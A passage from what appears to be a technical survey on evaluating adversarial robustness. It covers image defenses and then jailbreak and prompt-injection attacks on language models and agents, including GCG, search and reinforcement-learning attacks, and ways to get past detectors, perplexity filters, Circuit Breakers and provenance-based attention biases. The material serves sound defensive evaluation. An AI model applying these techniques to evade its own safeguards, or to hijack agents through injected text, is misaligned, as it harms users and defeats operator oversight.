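None of the five defenses built on an already robust network improved it, and four scored lower than the network alone. Most of these tests used 1,000 images, so a gap of one or two points is only 10 to 20 images and could be chance. The detector-based defense's 5.5-point loss is much less likely to be chance. The defense that raises confidence could not have helped, because making a network more certain of its answer doesn't change the answer. The score under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, was 66.6% with and without that defense.

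The other four defenses started from networks with little or no robustness. The most effective one raised accuracy under attack to 33.7%, a real improvement but a smaller one than ordinary adversarial training achieves, and it made each prediction 176 times slower. Its designers had tested it with BPDA, although the whole defense was differentiable. Croce and colleagues instead computed the actual gradient and averaged it over 200 random draws. For the defense that compares altered copies, they averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images instead of using only the final one, which reduced accuracy from the reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

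Croce and colleagues recommend three tests for any test-time defense: attacks transferred from the static network, black-box attacks on both the static and defended networks, and a white-box attack on the full defense. The white-box attack should be the strongest, and if it isn't, it needs more work. Despite their results, they consider test-time adaptation a promising direction.

### Wrong gradients in diffusion-based purification

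Diffusion models soon became the main tool for cleaning images at test time. The best-known example is DiffPure, whose original paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

Attacking such a defense properly requires a gradient through every one of its many denoising steps. Storing all the intermediate calculations takes too much memory, so early attacks approximated the gradient. A better method, called checkpointing, stores only the image *x*<sub>k</sub> after each step. It then works backward, recomputing one step at a time and applying the chain rule:

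$$\nabla_{x_k}L=\Big(\frac{\partial x_{k+1}}{\partial x_k}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_{k+1}}L$$

Evidence against these defenses grew during 2024. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* gave the attacker the random numbers as well as the weights, and found that the defenses relied mostly on randomness to evade attacks and did little to remove the perturbation. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that averaging gradients over all random draws makes attacks ineffective, and proposed attacking selected draws instead.

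Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found a more mundane problem, namely errors in the gradient code of earlier evaluations:

- Attacks averaged too few random draws, because the software purified the copies one after another. DiffBreak runs up to 128 in parallel for CIFAR-10.
- Rounding made the recomputed time steps differ slightly from the original ones.
- The backward pass didn't reuse the original random numbers. This hardly matters for plain purification, but it can ruin the gradient when the denoising is guided by quantities that depend on those numbers.
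- The code ignored the gradient that flows through guidance, where the defense steers the denoising by comparing it with the input image. Some recent defenses start from pure noise and use the input *only* for guidance.
- DiffHammer's own code contained a faulty version of an approximate gradient.

With these errors fixed, AutoAttack did much better than in earlier studies, even when Kassis and colleagues scored each image on a single purification. They also used a stricter score, which counts an image as lost if any of *N* purifications fails. For *S* images, with *A*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 if purification *i* of image *j* fails, it is

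$$1-\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}\max_{i\le N}A_{ij}$$

Robust accuracy then fell below 17.19%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because repeated tries favor the attacker (the "Nag Factor"). The figure therefore isn't comparable with the 43% for one purification defense, which Du and colleagues measured by averaging over runs.

Kassis and colleagues also found that specialized attacks such as DiffHammer did worse than ordinary attacks that used correct gradients, which fits the 2020 advice to keep attacks simple. A tester can catch many gradient errors by shortening the purification to a few steps, fixing the random numbers, and comparing the computed gradient with a finite-difference estimate.

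Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness to norm-limited attacks, but another attack still brought accuracy to about 0%. That attack makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels, which denoising doesn't easily remove, and limits them by how similar the images look instead of by a norm. This result therefore doesn't refute a claim restricted to changes of up to 8/255, but it shows that the robustness doesn't extend to other subtle changes.

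*TARO* (2026) reports the same 0.0% for two standard diffusion defenses under this attack, and a much better result for its own purifier. That purifier also held up against images made to fool one of the standard defenses, but such transferred images are a weak check on a new defense. So far, all of these results come from the purifier's designers.

### Whether a purpose-built attack is a fair test

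An adversarial example within the stated limits refutes a robustness claim, even if the attack was built specifically for that defense. Designers may object that any defense looks bad under such an attack, but real attackers have no reason to restrict themselves to public tools. Tramèr and colleagues also note that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that blocks it without being robust, so a fixed set of attacks is never enough. Of the thirteen defenses they tested, they completely broke two against which AutoAttack had only partial success. They offered all thirteen design teams their code or adversarial examples, and twelve replied and confirmed the results.

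The objection carries more weight when the claim is that a new defense improves on a baseline. Testers who spend weeks attacking the new defense and an afternoon attacking the baseline could miss a real improvement, so they should put similar effort into both. The risk is small when the baseline is a conventional adversarially trained network, since further attacks on such networks have barely lowered the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

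Breaking one defense proves little about the general idea behind it. When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's preprocessing and attacked only the classifier, they couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%, although it had never been adversarially trained. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier slightly robust, even though the full defense fell far short of its designers' claims.

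## A worked case: the Ensemble everything everywhere defense

Fort and Lakshminarayanan, of Google DeepMind, published a layer ensemble defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" in August 2024 and presented it as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference. The design was unusual and its first results were excellent. An adaptive attack refuted those results by reducing the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%, although the attack itself contained a serious mistake at first.

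### Three changes to an ordinary network

The starting point is usually ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network already trained on ImageNet.

The defense shrinks each CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges the copies back to full size, and stacks them with the original as 12 color channels. Every copy gets its own random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and color. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the tiny, constant movements of the human eye. Each pixel of the smallest copy summarizes a block of 8 × 8 original pixels. If that pixel is a plain average of the block, a perturbation with random signs shrinks about eightfold, while one that brightens the whole block passes through in full. An attacker therefore has reason to use broad, smooth changes.

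A separate linear classifier predicts a label from each internal layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on the network's final output hardly affected these classifiers, except in the last few layers. When the attack made the network label a dog as a car, the classifiers at most layers still labeled it a dog. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly affected classifiers at nearby layers. But each attack targeted only one layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single change to the input could mislead the classifiers at most layers at once.

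The last part, CrossMax, combines the layers' scores. If it used a plain average, an attacker could change the prediction by pushing one layer's scores to an extreme. CrossMax limits this by using a high-ranking score for each label instead, an idea borrowed from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

### CrossMax on a small table

Let *Z*<sub>ic</sub> be the score that layer *i* gives to label *c*. CrossMax makes two subtractions and then picks one value per label:

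$$A_{ic}=Z_{ic}-\max_{c'}Z_{ic'},\qquad B_{ic}=A_{ic}-\max_{i'}A_{i'c},\qquad Y_c=\text{third-highest } B_{ic} \text{ over all layers } i$$

The first subtraction stops any one layer from dominating, and the second does the same for labels. The network returns the label with the highest *Y*. (For an ensemble of separate, equally good networks, the median replaces the third-highest value.)

This example uses a photograph of a cat, four layers and three labels. An attacker has pushed layer 4 strongly toward "truck". Each cell lists the values for cat, dog and truck, in that order.

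| Layer | Raw scores | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −1, −3 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −1, −5 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 0, −1, −1 | 0, 0, −1 |
| 4 (attacked) | 1, 2, 19 | −18, −17, 0 | −18, −16, 0 |

The raw scores average 3.25 for cat, 2.25 for dog and 5.5 for truck, so a plain average gives the wrong label, "truck". The third-highest values in the last column are 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −3 for truck, so CrossMax returns "cat". Raising layer 4's truck score from 19 to 100 would not change these third-highest values.

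The same table shows why gradients are a poor guide here. Truck's final score of −3 comes from layer 1, and small changes to the other three layers don't affect it. Suppose the attack therefore raises layer 1's truck score from its starting value of 1. Once that score passes 3, layer 3 ranks third and truck's gradient runs through layer 3 alone. Raising layer 1's truck score from 3 to 4 has no effect on any final score, but raising it above 5 changes the label to "truck". The gradient gives no indication of this. In the real network, fresh noise can also change which layer ranks third from one prediction to the next.

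### The claim in 2024

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense against the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives percent accuracy on 128 CIFAR-10 test images.

| ResNet-152 version | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.17 | 41.44 |
| With the layer ensemble | 87.14 | 53.12 |
| Three layer ensembles combined | 90.20 | 71.88 |
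| The same three, with adversarial training | 87.00 | 78.13 |

The best RobustBench entry on CIFAR-10 scored 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, three combined ensembles scored 48.16% without adversarial training and 51.28% with it, compared with 42.67% for the best RobustBench entry.

There were good reasons to take this claim seriously. Clean accuracy was high, so the robustness had not come at the expense of accuracy on ordinary images. Most versions used no adversarial training, which nearly every leading entry relies on, and the others used only one FGSM step per batch. The evaluation used the standard attack software, in the version meant for randomized networks. And when Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed images toward a chosen label, the results made sense to a person. A pear became two apples, and a cloud became a snowy mountain. They proposed that a network whose adversarial examples usually look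 meaningful will also be robust. But those images came from changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the budget in the claim.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" also tested for gradient masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with a plain average in an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network. Robust accuracy dropped from 57.81% to 39.06%. The paper argued that accidental masking would have caused a much larger drop. The test is weak because the random noise stayed on in both versions and could have hidden adversarial examples in each.

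The first of two problems visible in the published numbers is sample size. A score of 78.13% on 128 images has a 95% interval of about 70% to 84%, which includes the existing record of 73.71%. The CIFAR-100 result used 512 images, but its interval without adversarial training, about 44% to 52%, is above the old record.

The second problem is the scoring. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the network's accuracy when the finished attack images are fed back into it, but the accuracies they list for individual attacks are lower. For a smaller ResNet-18 version, tested on 1,024 images, the headline accuracy is 64.06% and the lowest for an individual attack is 44.53%. A known fault in AutoAttack's randomized version would produce this pattern. If that fault is the cause, the headline figure overstates the defense's robustness, and the lower figure may count some chance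 errors as successful attacks.

### The re-evaluation

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr published *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which presents an attack on the defense. They revised the paper in 2025 with more co-authors and gave it the title used so far in this account. The results below are from the revised version, which tested Fort and Lakshminarayanan's released code on 100 images, without adversarial training.

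Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the standard attacks worked. A plot of the loss around an image showed a spiky surface, and in the unit test the attack found the planted example only 60% of the time, when passing required 95%. The defense's AutoAttack score was therefore unreliable.

They then improved the attack in steps, using techniques from the previous section. All rows are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

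| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| Transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 |
| With further tuning | 11.3 |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9 |

Removing CrossMax from the network under attack lowered measured robustness the most, by 21.4 points. The attacked images still had to fool the full defense, so CrossMax had mainly been making existing adversarial examples harder to find. Averaging over the noise lowered robustness by another 5.1 points. The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps, and averaging might have mattered more if it had come first. Tuning involved no new idea but lowered robustness by a further 16.2 points. A tester who stopped before tuning, at 27.5%, would have had a respectable adaptive attack but an estimate more than twice the final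 one.

Sampling error can't explain the gap between the released network's accuracy and the claimed 61.8%, because even with only 100 images, the upper end of the 95% interval is near 19%. The remaining accuracy is also close to the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% under AutoAttack to 14%. The network keeps some resistance, since guessing would give 1%, but its accuracy is well below the 42.67% of the best adversarially trained entry of the time.

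### The bug in the first attack

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero. Fort tried to reproduce this with his own attack code, which tracked the size of every change, and got inconsistent results. He then read the attackers' code and found that their changes to the images exceeded the budget, as he recounts in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). Zhang agreed by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake publicly two days later.

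The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the projection kept every value within 8/255 of the round's starting image. But each new round started from the previous round's altered image and measured the budget from there. A pixel value of 60 could rise to 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 84 in the third, and 20 rounds could change a value by up to 160/255. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four.

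Changes that large can't test a claim about 8/255. After 16 rounds, the code could change each pixel by half the brightness range, and no classifier can beat chance against changes of that size. The error was also easy to miss in the results because the attackers expected low accuracy. An attacker who gets a surprisingly low score is less likely to suspect the attack than a defender who gets a surprisingly high one, and may just conclude that the attack is good.

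For the revised version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial examples and checked them in a separate script. The script has to load the original test images afresh, since the attack's own idea of the "original" was exactly what had gone wrong. It then needs only a few lines:

1. Compute the largest difference between each saved image and its original, and reject the image if the difference exceeds ε.
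2. Check that every value lies between black and full brightness.
3. Run the saved image through the complete defense and record the label.

For a randomized defense like this one, the third step needs several fresh runs per image. Saving the images in an ordinary 8-bit format can also change their values slightly through rounding, which may undo an attack that only narrowly succeeded. Publishing the saved images lets the defense's designers repeat the check without running or reading the attack code. In this case, that would have settled in minutes a dispute that took a reimplementation and a code review.

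### Fort's reply and the untested versions

Fort accepted that attacks within the budget do some damage, but argued that the defense keeps "non-trivial" robustness. He pointed out that the released code was only a quick demonstration. He built a stronger network from all 54 layers of ResNet-152 and measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack. His note appeared before the revised re-evaluation, so it responds to the near-zero result and not the later 14%, which is not far from his figure. Fort calls his result preliminary, gives no sample size, and used a different attack on a different network. Even if accurate, 20% is less than half of the original 48%.

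Fort also argues that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what an image shows, in which case the network's new label isn't really a mistake. At a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of labels. The network had labeled a house as a road and a view of the sea as a mountain, and most of the audience chose the same wrong labels.

This is possible for some CIFAR images, which are tiny and often ambiguous. But two examples and a short list of answers are weak evidence, and a proper test would also include the unaltered images and attacked images made for other networks. The argument also can't explain most of the lost accuracy. If changes of 8/255 turned most images into something else, adversarially trained networks would fail on them too, but the best one on CIFAR-10 still labels about 74% of images correctly under attacks of that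 size.

The re-evaluation did not cover the larger networks behind the 2024 paper's 72% on CIFAR-10, or the adversarially trained ones behind its 78% and 51%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan never released these networks, so outsiders have not been able to attack them. The reported numbers are AutoAttack scores for a design on which AutoAttack is known to fail, so they are weak evidence of a gain. The adversarially trained versions could well keep more than 11%, because adversarial training is the only part of the defense with a good record elsewhere. A tester would need to compare them with an adversarially trained ResNet-152 without the three changes before crediting any of that robustness to the architecture.

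## Adaptive attacks on defended language models

A short script could settle the dispute over the ensemble defense because a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a fixed list of labels leave little to interpret. Language models read and write text and have no such budget or list, so a tester has to decide which inputs the attacker may use and which outputs count as a success.

Most tests cover two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input, usually from the user, that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Injections are most dangerous for agents, which are language models that use tools to do things like send emails or make payments.

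### Why text is harder to test than images

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the move to language models also made attacks and defenses harder to define. In image tests, the correct answer depends on the input, so a norm limit keeps the attacker's changes small enough that a cat still looks like a cat. With language models, bomb-making instructions are a bad answer to any input, so a jailbreaker can write anything at any length. If the weights are public, the attacker can also retrain the model.

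Searching for attacks is also harder. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. PGD can change a pixel slightly, but a small step away from one token's embedding usually lands on a vector that belongs to no token. The standard workaround is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on these candidates and keeps the best one. For an added string *S*, it usually minimizes

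$$L(S)=-\log P\big(\text{target}\mid \text{prompt containing } S\big)$$

where the target is the opening of a compliant answer. A typical run tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to choose just 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of that length. The target is also only a proxy, since a model can start out compliant and then refuse.

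Algorithms are far better than people at finding adversarial images, but skilled people often beat algorithms at attacking language models. These people use role play, social engineering and conversations over several turns, which are hard to express as a loss function. Evaluation is also difficult because another language model usually has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and companies update their models without notice, so outsiders can't always repeat a test.

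Rando and colleagues consider the objection that preventing a harmful output in every context might be simpler than classifying every image correctly. However, an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what a model must never output. Another objection is that newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept this as progress on average-case failures but see little improvement in the worst case.

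### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported adaptive attacks on twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. All their attacks follow one loop: propose candidate texts, score the model's responses, select the most promising candidates, and update the method that proposes new ones. They used four versions of it:

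- **Gradient attacks** propose token replacements, as GCG does. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable on text and used them on only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking language model. It sees the target's response and a score, tries again for up to five rounds, and has its weights adjusted to favor what worked.
- **Search** keeps a pool of candidates and asks a language model to rewrite some of them. Another model grades the results from 1 to 10. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
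- **Human attackers** competed for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, which included special instructions in the prompt, separate detectors and further training of the model. The attacks succeeded on more than 90% of tasks for most defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense and often kept the original paper's benchmark. Their results are therefore enough to refute the original claims, but they don't show which defenses are stronger than others.

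The competition allowed a partial comparison of people and search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each combination and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search. The success rate per submission was often very low. It was 0.2% to 0.3% against GPT-5 Mini with a defense that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Reporting only this rate would make the defense look strong.

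Some defenses held up better. With the detector PIGuard, search succeeded on 71% of tasks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 100% without it. But the detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Against GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defense and on 47% with Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. This apparent gain is uncertain because it comes from single search runs on 80 tasks, and results varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they have not shown this.

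### Defenses that change the network

Three of the twelve defenses change the model's weights. StruQ trains the model to keep instructions separate from data, and MetaSecAlign trains it to resist injected instructions. Circuit Breakers interferes with the internal activations that lead to harmful answers.

| Defense | Earlier attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 3.8% on average (Llama-3-8B) | 100% |
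| StruQ | 4% under GCG | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% under a static attack | 96% |

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from a finished model and train small add-on matrices while its original weights stay frozen. They use two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. Let *h*(*x*) be the original model's internal activations on a text *x*, and *h′*(*x*) those of the modified model. The two losses are

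$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{h(x_s)\cdot h'(x_s)}{\lVert h(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert h'(x_s)\rVert}\Big),\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

with *x*<sub>s</sub> from the circuit breaker set and *x*<sub>r</sub> from the retain set. The rerouting loss is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, with negative values set to zero. If the old activations are (1, 0) and the new ones (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once they are at right angles, and the model then tends to produce gibberish instead of a harmful answer. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both losses.

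Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic" because the activations behind a harmful answer should be the same whichever attack elicited it. That holds only if the training texts cover all the internal states from which the model can produce harmful output. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, the defense reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%. It also reduced the success rate of an attack that changes the embeddings directly, instead of searching for real tokens, from 80.4% to 9.6%.

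The 9.6% success rate should have been a warning, because an attacker with free control of the embeddings faces almost no constraint and should succeed nearly always, as in an unbounded attack on an image classifier. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*) raised the rate to 51.7% by changing the optimizer and the starting text. It rose to 100% when they sampled 20 answers during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without the defense.

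Embedding attacks matter mainly for models with public weights, because users of a hosted model can submit only text. The embedding result therefore showed that the original test was faulty, but not how well the defense resists ordinary prompts. Nasr and colleagues later tested this with a reinforcement learning attack that uses ordinary text, and it reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

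The low scores for StruQ and its relative SecAlign had another cause. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the original tests mainly used one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Such a test may mostly measure whether the model learned to ignore that instruction. In the re-evaluation, adapting GCG to the defenses' format raised GCG's success by about 20 percentage points on one benchmark.

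MetaSecAlign's result also shows why a matched baseline matters. The model is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3 70B. Search succeeded on 100% of tasks against the original Llama model and 96% against MetaSecAlign, so the extra training barely reduced the success rate, though it raised the median number of queries in a successful search from 14 to 37.

### Eight defenses for agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses with attacks tailored to them. The tests used 100 cases and two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the attacker had white-box access. Every attack succeeded more than half the time.

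The attacks on language models resemble those on image defenses. To get past a detector, attackers optimized a weighted sum of two losses, one for making the agent call the attacker's tool and one for making the text look harmless. One detector flagged 61% of the original injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. Another defense filters out text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. GCG's strings, which are often gibberish, succeeded only 24% of the time on Vicuna. A variant that builds more natural text one token at a time succeeded 76% of the time.

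Zhan and colleagues also adversarially fine-tuned the Vicuna agent, which cut the success rate of plain injections from 56% to 12%. Their adaptive attack raised it back above 50%. They note that adaptive attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than the original injections did against undefended ones. This doesn't show that the defenses do harm, because the original injections contained no optimized text.

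A stronger attack would probably succeed more often against these defenses. Zhan and colleagues optimized only the agent's first action, and their attacks helped least with the second step of stealing data. But they did not test combinations of defenses, and an attack success rate above 50% on two small models is weak evidence about much more capable agents.

### A transformer that labels the origin of each token

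A fine-tuned model has to work out from the text which instructions to obey. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) instead builds the source of each token into the architecture. Its provenance-aware transformer gives every token a label, called a ring. Ring 0 marks the operator's instructions, ring 1 the model's own earlier output, ring 2 the user and other trusted content, and ring 3 untrusted outside content. The application assigns the rings, so an attacker can't change them by writing different text.

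The rings enter the network in two places. Each ring *r* has a learned vector *e*<sub>r</sub>, which the network scales by a learned number α and adds to the token's embedding. The rings also change attention, the step in which each token collects information from earlier ones. Token *i* normally weights token *j* according to a score computed from a query vector *q*<sub>i</sub> and a key vector *k*<sub>j</sub>. The new architecture adds a bias *B* that depends only on the two rings:

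$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+B_{r_i,r_j}$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors. Softmax then turns the scores into weights. The bias starts at a large negative value, −δ, when a token in ring 1 or 2 looks at one in ring 3, and at zero otherwise. Training then adjusts it. A bias of −10, for example, shrinks the untrusted token's weight relative to the others by a factor of about 22,000.

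The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. NeuExe is another white-box attack that optimizes injected text. "Fine-tuning only" means the same training without the new components.

| Version | GCG | NeuExe |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 50.71% | 48.44% |
| Fine-tuning only | 3.19% | 19.69% |
| Provenance-aware | 1.44% | 1.56% |

The fall from 50.71% to 1.44% under GCG is mostly due to fine-tuning, which alone accounts for 47.5 of the 49.3 points. That leaves 1.75 points for the architecture's new components. The NeuExe result, with a gap of 18 points, is better evidence for the design, although the paper's text and table give slightly different NeuExe figures.

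When the researchers set the bias to zero after training, attack success on Llama-3-8B rose to between 68% and 90% on four sets of static injections, above the original model's 17% to 32%. The trained network's robustness to these injections therefore depends mostly on the bias. This suggests that an attack able to overcome the bias would meet little further resistance.

#### Does the attacker have a gradient to follow?

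Zhang and colleagues correctly note that no change to the text can move a token out of ring 3, so the attacker has "no gradient signal" for changing its origin. They argue that the defense therefore resists optimization, but an attacker only needs to change the model's output. Ring 3 tokens can still affect the output as long as their attention weights are above zero, and the attacker can try to offset a bias of −10 by raising the ordinary attention score by 10. GCG ranks candidate tokens by their gradients, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor would not change the ranking. If the gradients became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, that would be gradient masking.

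If the bias blocked ring 3 completely, the attack would fail, but the model couldn't use the untrusted document either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design also suppresses legitimate content in ring 3. Their training data avoids this problem by putting only the injected instruction in ring 3 and the surrounding document in ring 2. A real application couldn't identify the injected instruction, so it would have to put the whole web page in ring 3. Their main utility test uses general instructions without retrieved documents, so it doesn't test whether the model could still summarize such a page.

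Both GCG and NeuExe had access to the defended network's weights, but neither was designed to defeat the attention bias. Several further tests would be more informative:

- **Attack the attention scores.** Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, used an attention-based attack to reach success rates of up to 70% against StruQ and SecAlign. For this design, the loss could reward high scores between the model's own tokens and those in ring 3.
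- **Weaken the bias and transfer.** A tester could optimize the text with the bias at zero, restore the bias in stages, and run the result on the full model. Removing CrossMax exposed the ensemble defense in a similar way.
- **Optimize each case separately.** Zhang and colleagues looked for universal strings that work across many inputs, which is harder for the attacker than finding a new string for each input.
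- **Use attacks without gradients.** Search, reinforcement learning and human attackers could all succeed where the gradient is useless.
- **Change the ring 3 embeddings freely.** If even this fails, either almost no information gets through or the attack isn't working. The tester can tell which by checking whether the model can still answer questions about ring 3 text.
- **Get the model to repeat the injection.** Its own output belongs to ring 1, so an instruction that it quotes or summarizes in one step might count as trusted in the next.

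A fair test would put whole documents in ring 3 and report both attack success and accuracy on tasks that need those documents. It would also compare the design with the fine-tuning-only version under equally strong attacks. Without such a test, the evidence supports the claim that the design helps against two attacks, but not that the architecture enforces a trust boundary.

### When the judge is wrong

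All these success rates depend on how the tester recognizes a successful attack. Success is easiest to recognize with agents, because software can check whether the agent called the attacker's tool, but Nasr and colleagues found cases where the automatic check failed, and they had people rule on disputed submissions. Jailbreak tests usually rely on a language model as a judge, which can count a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one.

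A false positive occurs when a judge counts a harmless answer as a successful attack. Some judges do this with almost any answer that isn't a refusal. An optimizer can also exploit the scoring rule. In the StruQ tests, the attacking model learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target likely to echo it, which earned a high score but showed little about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

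A false negative occurs when the judge misses a successful attack, for example because the attack text in an answer fools the judge too. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defense filters answers with the same judge that scores it. That defense would get a perfect score by definition, however many harmful answers the judge missed.

Checking only the reported successes can't catch false negatives. Schwinn and Geisler read samples of both kinds and found one false positive among 20 outputs that the judge had called harmful and three false negatives among 20 that it had called harmless. If *s* is the measured success rate, *a* the share of "harmful" verdicts that are wrong and *b* the share of "harmless" verdicts that are wrong, the corrected rate is

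$$s(1-a)+(1-s)\,b$$

With *a* = 5% and *b* = 15%, a measured rate of 50% becomes 55%, but a measured rate of 5% becomes 19%. Missed successes matter most when a defense looks strong. These error rates are only illustrative, since three errors in 20 are compatible with a true *b* of anywhere from 5% to 36%. *b* may also be much lower for a defense that mostly gives plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. Testers should estimate both rates for each defense by reading a random sample of the answers judged successes and of those judged failures, preferably without knowing which model wrote each answer or what the judge decided.

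## Deciding how much attack effort is enough

When an attack fails, the tester can report the robust accuracy measured so far or try another attack. Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so further attacks can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. Failed attacks can't prove that the estimate has reached the true value, however many the tester runs, so testers need a rule for stopping and, if possible, a lower bound.

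### Stopping rules

The tester can stop as soon as a valid attack refutes the robustness claim. Deciding when to stop is harder if every attack so far has failed.

The usual rule is to stop when more effort no longer changes the result. The tester repeatedly doubles the number of attack steps and restarts, and records robust accuracy after each doubling. For a randomized defense, the tester also doubles the number of random draws per gradient. How stable the accuracy must be depends on the claim. For a claimed gain of 3 points, a tester might wait until two doublings in a row each change the accuracy of both the defended network and the baseline by less than half a point.

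The Good–Turing estimate roughly predicts how many new images another restart of the attack would break. The tester runs *n* restarts on every image, including those that earlier restarts broke, counts the images that exactly one restart broke, and divides that count by *n*. If 20 restarts on 1,000 images leave 12 images that exactly one restart broke, the next restart should break about 0.6 new images, and another 20 should break no more than about 12 new ones.

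When more effort stops improving one kind of attack, another kind may still succeed. Against the ensemble defense of Fort and Lakshminarayanan, for example, a transfer attack did far better than 500 steps of PGD. The tester should therefore also vary the type of attack, and continue until a new type fools the network on hardly any images that the others didn't. Testing a modified architecture requires at least a transfer attack from a simplified copy, an attack that doesn't use gradients, and an attack designed for that architecture. Even these can be too little, since much of the ensemble defense's remaining robustness disappeared only after the attacks were tuned.

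An independent team's failure to break a defense is better evidence of robustness than the designers' failure, because the designers would rather see the defense survive. The independent team needs the code, the weights and enough time. But one team's failure still doesn't prove much. Gray Swan is a security company that runs contests in which people attack AI models for prizes. Alongside its November 2026 contest, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 attackers, of whom only 1,179 found a successful attack. A test that relied on just one of the other 3,329 would have made the models look more robust than they were.

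Most testing ends when the money or time runs out. The report should then state how much computation each attack used per input, so that the next tester knows how much to exceed. That figure is part of the evidence for robustness, but the claim itself shouldn't be limited to it, for the same reason that "robust to 100 steps" is a poor claim.

### What repeated attempts add

Attackers of language models can often try again after a failed attempt. In late 2025, Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that had worked on several models in its contests. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

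If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance regardless of the target and of earlier failures, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.047)^k$$

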